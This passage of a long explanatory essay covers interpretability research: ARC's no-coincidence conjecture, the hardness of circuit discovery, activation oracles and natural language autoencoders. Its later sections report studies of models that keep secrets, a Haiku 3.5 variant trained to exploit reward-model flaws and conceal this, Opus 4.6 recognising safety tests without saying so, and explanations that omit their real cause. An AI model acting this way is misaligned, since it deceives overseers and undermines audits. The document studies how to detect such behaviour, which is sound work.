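Language models raise a further problem, because nobody can write down the distribution of texts that people will send them. ARC is willing to learn that distribution from samples. ARC reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped the world's text to fool them.

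### Whether every surprising behaviour has a reason

The programme depends on the belief that a network's performance always has an explanation. ARC takes this from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

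The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is built from simple logic gates. It maps each string of bits to a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that scrambled its inputs at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

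(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 3, this probability is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 5,000. For n = 10, it is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a checking algorithm V with the following properties:

- V receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it receives.
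- For every circuit C that has property P, there is some advice, no longer than a fixed power of the circuit's size, that makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, which V checks. V is allowed to make some mistakes. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no apparent pattern has about a 37 percent chance of having property P. V must accept every such circuit that has the property. If the only available explanation is that the first n bits don't change, V must also accept the circuits that lack the property, because the same explanation applies to them. An accepted explanation therefore makes a behaviour plausible but doesn't prove it.

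This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim about proofs. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. NP = coNP means that if a problem's solutions are easy to check, there is also a short, checkable proof whenever no solution exists. ARC thinks its conjecture is true but probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck.

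There is little direct evidence either way. Neyman, also of ARC, reports that small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. Small circuits have little room for less obvious structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture closer to machine learning. They show that wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if their activation function averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Such networks could serve as the baseline for pure chance, as random circuits do in ARC's version.

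If the conjecture is true, V would check heuristic arguments the way a proof checker checks proofs. But we still wouldn't know how to find the advice, and the advice might not describe a mechanism. The conjecture also doesn't cover the behaviours that matter in language models, because property P concerns only one pattern of zeros.

If the conjecture is false, some circuits have an astonishing property but no short explanation that anyone could check. ARC says this might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction. That would be reasonable for an organisation that wants a method for every network, but the counterexamples might look nothing like the networks people train. *refuting NCP*, a set of online notes, takes roughly this view, proposing that the principle should hold for compressible systems and fail in general. Trained networks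 may well be compressible enough, but the case for explaining them would then rest on how training works, and a theorem about all circuits would add little to it.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if an explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to answer common questions about the circuits in an MLP. In the table, "efficient" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. An NP-complete problem has solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds them, and most computer scientists believe there is none. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult.

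| Question | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output when run alone? | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons whose patched activations bring about a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
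| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete, but manageable for small groups | coNP-hard, but manageable if both the group and the number of input neurons are small |
| Which circuit works alone, and what is one neuron it can't lose? | Efficient | Unknown |
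| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Efficient | Unknown |

Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder than finding one that works on a single input, because even checking a candidate is hard. For a single input, a researcher can run the circuit and compare its answer with the network's. A network with 100 yes-or-no input variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs to compare. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps to explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

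The difficulty remains even if the network has only a few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Looking for a quasi-minimal circuit instead can avoid this difficulty. Such a circuit has at least one neuron it can't work without, but may also contain any number of useless ones. To find one, a researcher can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time. If the whole network gives the right answer and an empty circuit doesn't, some removal must make the answer wrong. The circuit just before that removal works, and it needs the neuron that was removed next. This takes at most 1,000 runs for a network of 1,000 neurons, while testing every subset would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

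Many automatic searches work in roughly this way, which is why they finish. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these searches also tend to answer the easier question, returning circuits that work on the inputs tested but contain unnecessary parts.

These results describe the worst case, in which no efficient method can answer the hard questions for every possible network, assuming the usual beliefs about NP are right. They leave open whether the networks that people train are among the difficult ones. SAT solvers often solve large NP-complete problems from industry, and researchers could translate the table's NP-complete questions into a form these programs accept. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are unusually easy, because current searches often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. But most of that evidence comes from networks not trained to be readable, and the smaller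 circuits in weight-sparse transformers suggest that training can make the search easier.

The theorems also set a stricter standard than many explanations need. They require a circuit to match the network's output exactly. Researchers usually accept a close match, a case that Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work. A complete account can also use a circuit that isn't the smallest possible, as long as it is smaller than the network.

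Cryptography gives another reason to expect hard cases. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, nobody could efficiently work out its internal structure from the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that building the explanation this way need not take much more computing than the training itself. Outside auditors would then need access to the training run, since the final weights might not be enough.

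### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes a general method for understanding networks impossible in principle. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs 7". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

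The theorem depends on programs that may run forever. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever outputs 7. We could then use it to find out whether any program finishes, by blocking the program's own 7s and making it output 7 once it has finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a program finishes for all programs.

A fixed network with a limited input length always finishes computing. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads, from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length inputs, and the network processes each one in a known number of steps. An algorithm could run them all and answer any question about the network's outputs, as Gross and colleagues did for their four numbers. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to GPT-2. But running that many inputs is physically impossible, so the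 obstacle is the amount of computation, which the complexity results address.

The theorem can apply to systems built around a network. A model with unlimited running time and external memory may be able to carry out any program. If so, no algorithm can decide for all such systems whether they will ever take a certain action. A limit on running time makes the question decidable.

Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only methods that work for every program. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs are correct, often by writing them to make the proof easier. The theorem also concerns only what a program computes, not how it does so. Anyone with the weights can answer some questions about the mechanism by looking, such as whether one neuron feeds into another.

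## Instruments that are trained to describe activations in words

Some researchers have stopped looking for readable parts in a language model and instead train a second one to describe the first model's activations in English. Nobody can explain how the second model arrives at its descriptions, so users have to judge it by whether the descriptions are right. That is hardest to check when users don't already know what the activations contain, which is also when they most need a description.

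### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one or more placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own early activation h:

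h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (v / ‖v‖)

This keeps the direction of v but makes it as long as h, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers.

The oracle learns from about a million examples whose correct answers come from the source text. In some, it answers questions about instructions the assistant received, such as to act like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

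The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma 2 each gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59 percent against 52 percent. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also at least matched the best method that used only the model's text. That method had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

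An oracle could answer correctly through text inversion, which means reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text. Text inversion can't explain the Taboo result, because the secret word was not in the text. The oracle's weights didn't contain the secret either, since Karvonen and colleagues had trained it on the ordinary model and only then applied it to the secret-keeping versions. Apart from any lucky guesses, the word must have come from the activations.

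Another check used models trained on biographies of 100 invented people. The researchers gave a model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the openly available models were right about 14 percent of the time, up from 5 percent without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. When asked directly, the openly available models answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly. The oracles thus recovered some information that was not in the text, but far less than the models could state. Some of those facts may not have been in the activations, because the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

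Oracles also answer when they have little information, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. About four of every 20 answers from the Taboo test would be right, with no indication of which ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in two of the three usual kinds of training data and warns that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

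Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their method resembles an SAE, but has a passage of English in the middle instead of a list of features. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

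‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. It works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model under study. In the verbalizer's prompt, the activation takes the place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from.
2. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many texts by listing what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. Train both copies on pairs of activations and summaries.
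3. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of an activation, and reward those from which the reconstructor rebuilds it best.
4. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions, and repeat with new activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the activations' variance after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80 percent at the end of training. Even at the top of that range, a fifth of the variance remained unexplained.

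The summaries were essential. In early experiments without them, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose, because the two models had developed a code that people couldn't understand.

### What a good reconstruction shows

A high score shows that the text contains enough information for this reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation, but a person reading the same text may learn much less, or something false.

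Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a message has many spelling mistakes, and the second is 1 if its writer is a child. Only the second number makes the model give simpler answers. In the training text, the two numbers are always equal.

| Description of a child's message | Rebuilt activation | Error | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The writer is a child" | (1, 1) | 0 | None |
| "The text has many spelling mistakes" | (1, 1) | 0 | Leaves out the cause of the simpler answer |
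| "The writer is a child in Ohio" | (1, 1) | 0 | Adds a detail that the activation doesn't contain |

All three descriptions get a perfect score because the reconstructor has learned that spelling mistakes and children go together. It fills in the second number even when the description leaves it out, and it ignores Ohio.

The reconstructor can fill in details that a description never mentions, because it starts as the first layers of the model it is trained to imitate. If a description resembles the original text, those layers will tend to compute similar activations. The verbalizer sometimes quotes the text, but it can't copy everything because the training texts are often longer than a description is allowed to be.

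Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several controls against these problems. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another model compared the descriptions with the original text to look for invented details. Many claims were false, and the share of false claims hardly changed as the reconstruction score improved. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific ones. For a text on Korean history, one description correctly identified the subject but named a historical source that was not in the text. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

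They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. In the example above, this test would identify the invented "in Ohio" as false, because deleting it changes nothing, but would miss the problem with the description that mentions only spelling mistakes, because the whole reconstruction depends on that phrase.

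These checks also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can read. People mostly want to know about the model's plans and assumptions, which can't be checked against any text.

### Editing a description to change the output

One way to test a description of a model's plan is to edit the description and see whether the model's output changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes to related words. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

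However, the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, including text that describes no real plan. Adding a "mouse" direction might make "mouse" more likely even if the model had planned nothing. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the formula, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it must have worked through something that affects the model's choice.

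### Finding what the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to being tested. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

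The researchers could not observe the model's beliefs, so they checked whether the flags changed when those beliefs should. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the flag rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. Adding a steering vector for "this is a test" raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to test recognition, but the percentages mean little. If one description in 1,000 were wrongly flagged, sampling 50 per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts.

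The hardest test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Its training had included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of these flaws. AI agents with access to the descriptions could discover the hidden aim without seeing the training data, but SAE features didn't reliably help. When the agents could search the early training documents, including those about the study, ordinary search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

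The verbalizer in this audit started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained the Oxford study. When it described an activation as a "known reward model bias", it could have read this from the activation or drawn it from its weights. The difference might not matter to an auditor, since either source exposes the secret, but only the first would show what the activation contained. Researchers could distinguish the two by starting the verbalizer from an unaltered Haiku 3.5, much as Karvonen and colleagues did with their oracles.

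### A control that removes only the cause

It would be easier to ask a model why it gave an answer, but its explanation may have nothing to do with how it computed the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks what evidence could show that a model's explanation is based on the real cause of its answer. The experiments test models that explain themselves, but the same problem arises for models trained to describe activations.

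Eftekharizadeh had models answer multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the cue at most 1.8 percent of the time, and the fourth mentioned it 6.4 percent of the time. The cue may have played no part in the explanation, or it may have influenced the explanation without being mentioned.

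Researchers might offer three kinds of internal evidence that the explanation uses the cue. Eftekharizadeh pairs each kind with a null model that removes the cue's identity but otherwise keeps the test as similar as possible.

| Apparent evidence | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They may matter for writing any fluent text | Other components of the same kind and general importance |
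| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation run | Any foreign activation might do so | Activations from runs with a different cue or neutral text |
| A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | The network may store this without using it | A direction fitted in the same way after shuffling the cue labels |

Only the excess over the control counts as evidence:

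specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

In the three main models, every promising result failed its control. The result that came closest to passing used a direction that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Changing the activations along this direction had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

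Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and the rules for success before looking at the final test data, which reduces the chance of finding a positive result by trying many analyses. A fourth model later passed on one measure, but that result is hard to interpret because the real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts, and changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the model's answer. The failed tests covered only particular places in the network and particular strengths of intervention, so the cue could still have affected the explanations in ways they missed.

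The experiment with the odd numbers would not meet this standard, because its control was a random vector, and that kind of control proved too weak. A stricter control would make an unrelated edit to the same description, such as changing "formula" to "recipe", and pass the result through the same reconstructor. If that also produced many odd numbers, little of the effect would be due to the word "penalty".

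### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the word directions from their concept-swapping experiment to look for the internal content that a model is able to report. They calculated these directions with what they call a Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the network's final activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J. If w is the list of output weights for a word, then

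score of the word ≈ w · (J h)

shows how strongly the activation h disposes the model to produce that word, now or later. The rough equality leaves out a normalisation step. Usually only about 25 of the word directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by two neuroscientists, records that the study was still changing partly in response to their questions.

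The workspace accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance of the activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its large influence on what the model reports is partly a result of the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The results for silent reasoning are more informative. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6.

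Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 90 such questions, using directions for the unstated step that they had found without the lens. Swapping only the part inside the workspace changed the answer as predicted 61 percent of the time. Swapping everything outside it did so 28 percent of the time, but this fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the workspace part fixed. So most of the outside part's effect had passed through the workspace.

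Other abilities hardly depended on the workspace. After a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace did not stop the model from continuing in fluent Spanish or noticing when someone had inserted a French sentence. The replacement did change the model's answer to a question about a famous author in the passage's language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model could also break lines at about the right length while no number appeared in the workspace. It did use the workspace when asked how long a line was, and changing the numbers there changed its answer from 46 to 65.

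A model's own reports may therefore miss much of the processing that produces fluent text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass the workspace, and they can't predict which tasks will use the workspace. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, it lists them without showing how they relate, and it finds little in the first third of the network. The workspace could be larger than the part they found.

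A trained describer may not share the model's limits on what it can report. Descriptions let the reconstructor recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance, while the workspace accounts for 10 percent. If these proportions are similar across models, most of what the reconstructor recovers lies outside the workspace. Some of this may be information that the model can't report but another model can put into words, and the rest may be detail that the reconstructor fills in. A description could also miss the whole workspace and still recover 80 percent of the variance. Scoring the reconstruction separately inside and outside the workspace would show which part the descriptions miss.

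Some content may be impossible to describe in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can find it in the activations.

### Whether descriptions explain the network

Trained describers do best on the standard of covering all behaviours. The same verbalizer can describe an activation from a poem, a computer program or a conversation, whereas a circuit usually covers one narrow task. But nobody has shown that the descriptions cover every behaviour.

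They do much less to meet the other standards. A description of one layer at one position doesn't show how much of a behaviour it explains, and it can't list all the causal paths that lead to the output. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported a sum as 491 although its calculator tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers used attribution graphs to check whether it had relied on that earlier answer.

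Covering all inputs is even further off, because a verbalizer can describe only activations that someone has produced by running the model. A dangerous response to an input that nobody tries would go undescribed. Even for inputs that have been run, because each activation's description can take up to 500 tokens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

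Karvonen and colleagues accept that their oracles trade insight into mechanisms for convenience. An opaque instrument can still help people understand a network if they can confirm what it suggests. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, as though it had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. So the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and found some. They could check and correct this cause without trusting the verbalizer.

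That is enough for someone who takes the pragmatic position, but a complete account would also have to explain how the network got from a few misleading cues to an answer in Russian. A large collection of accurate descriptions might not provide this, just as a record of every position in a chess game doesn't explain why the players chose their moves. Researchers could test whether people had learned the mechanism by showing them descriptions from early layers and asking them to predict how a particular change would affect later layers and the output. People who could do this for new cases without consulting the verbalizer again would understand something about the network, rather than just having the verbalizer's predictions.
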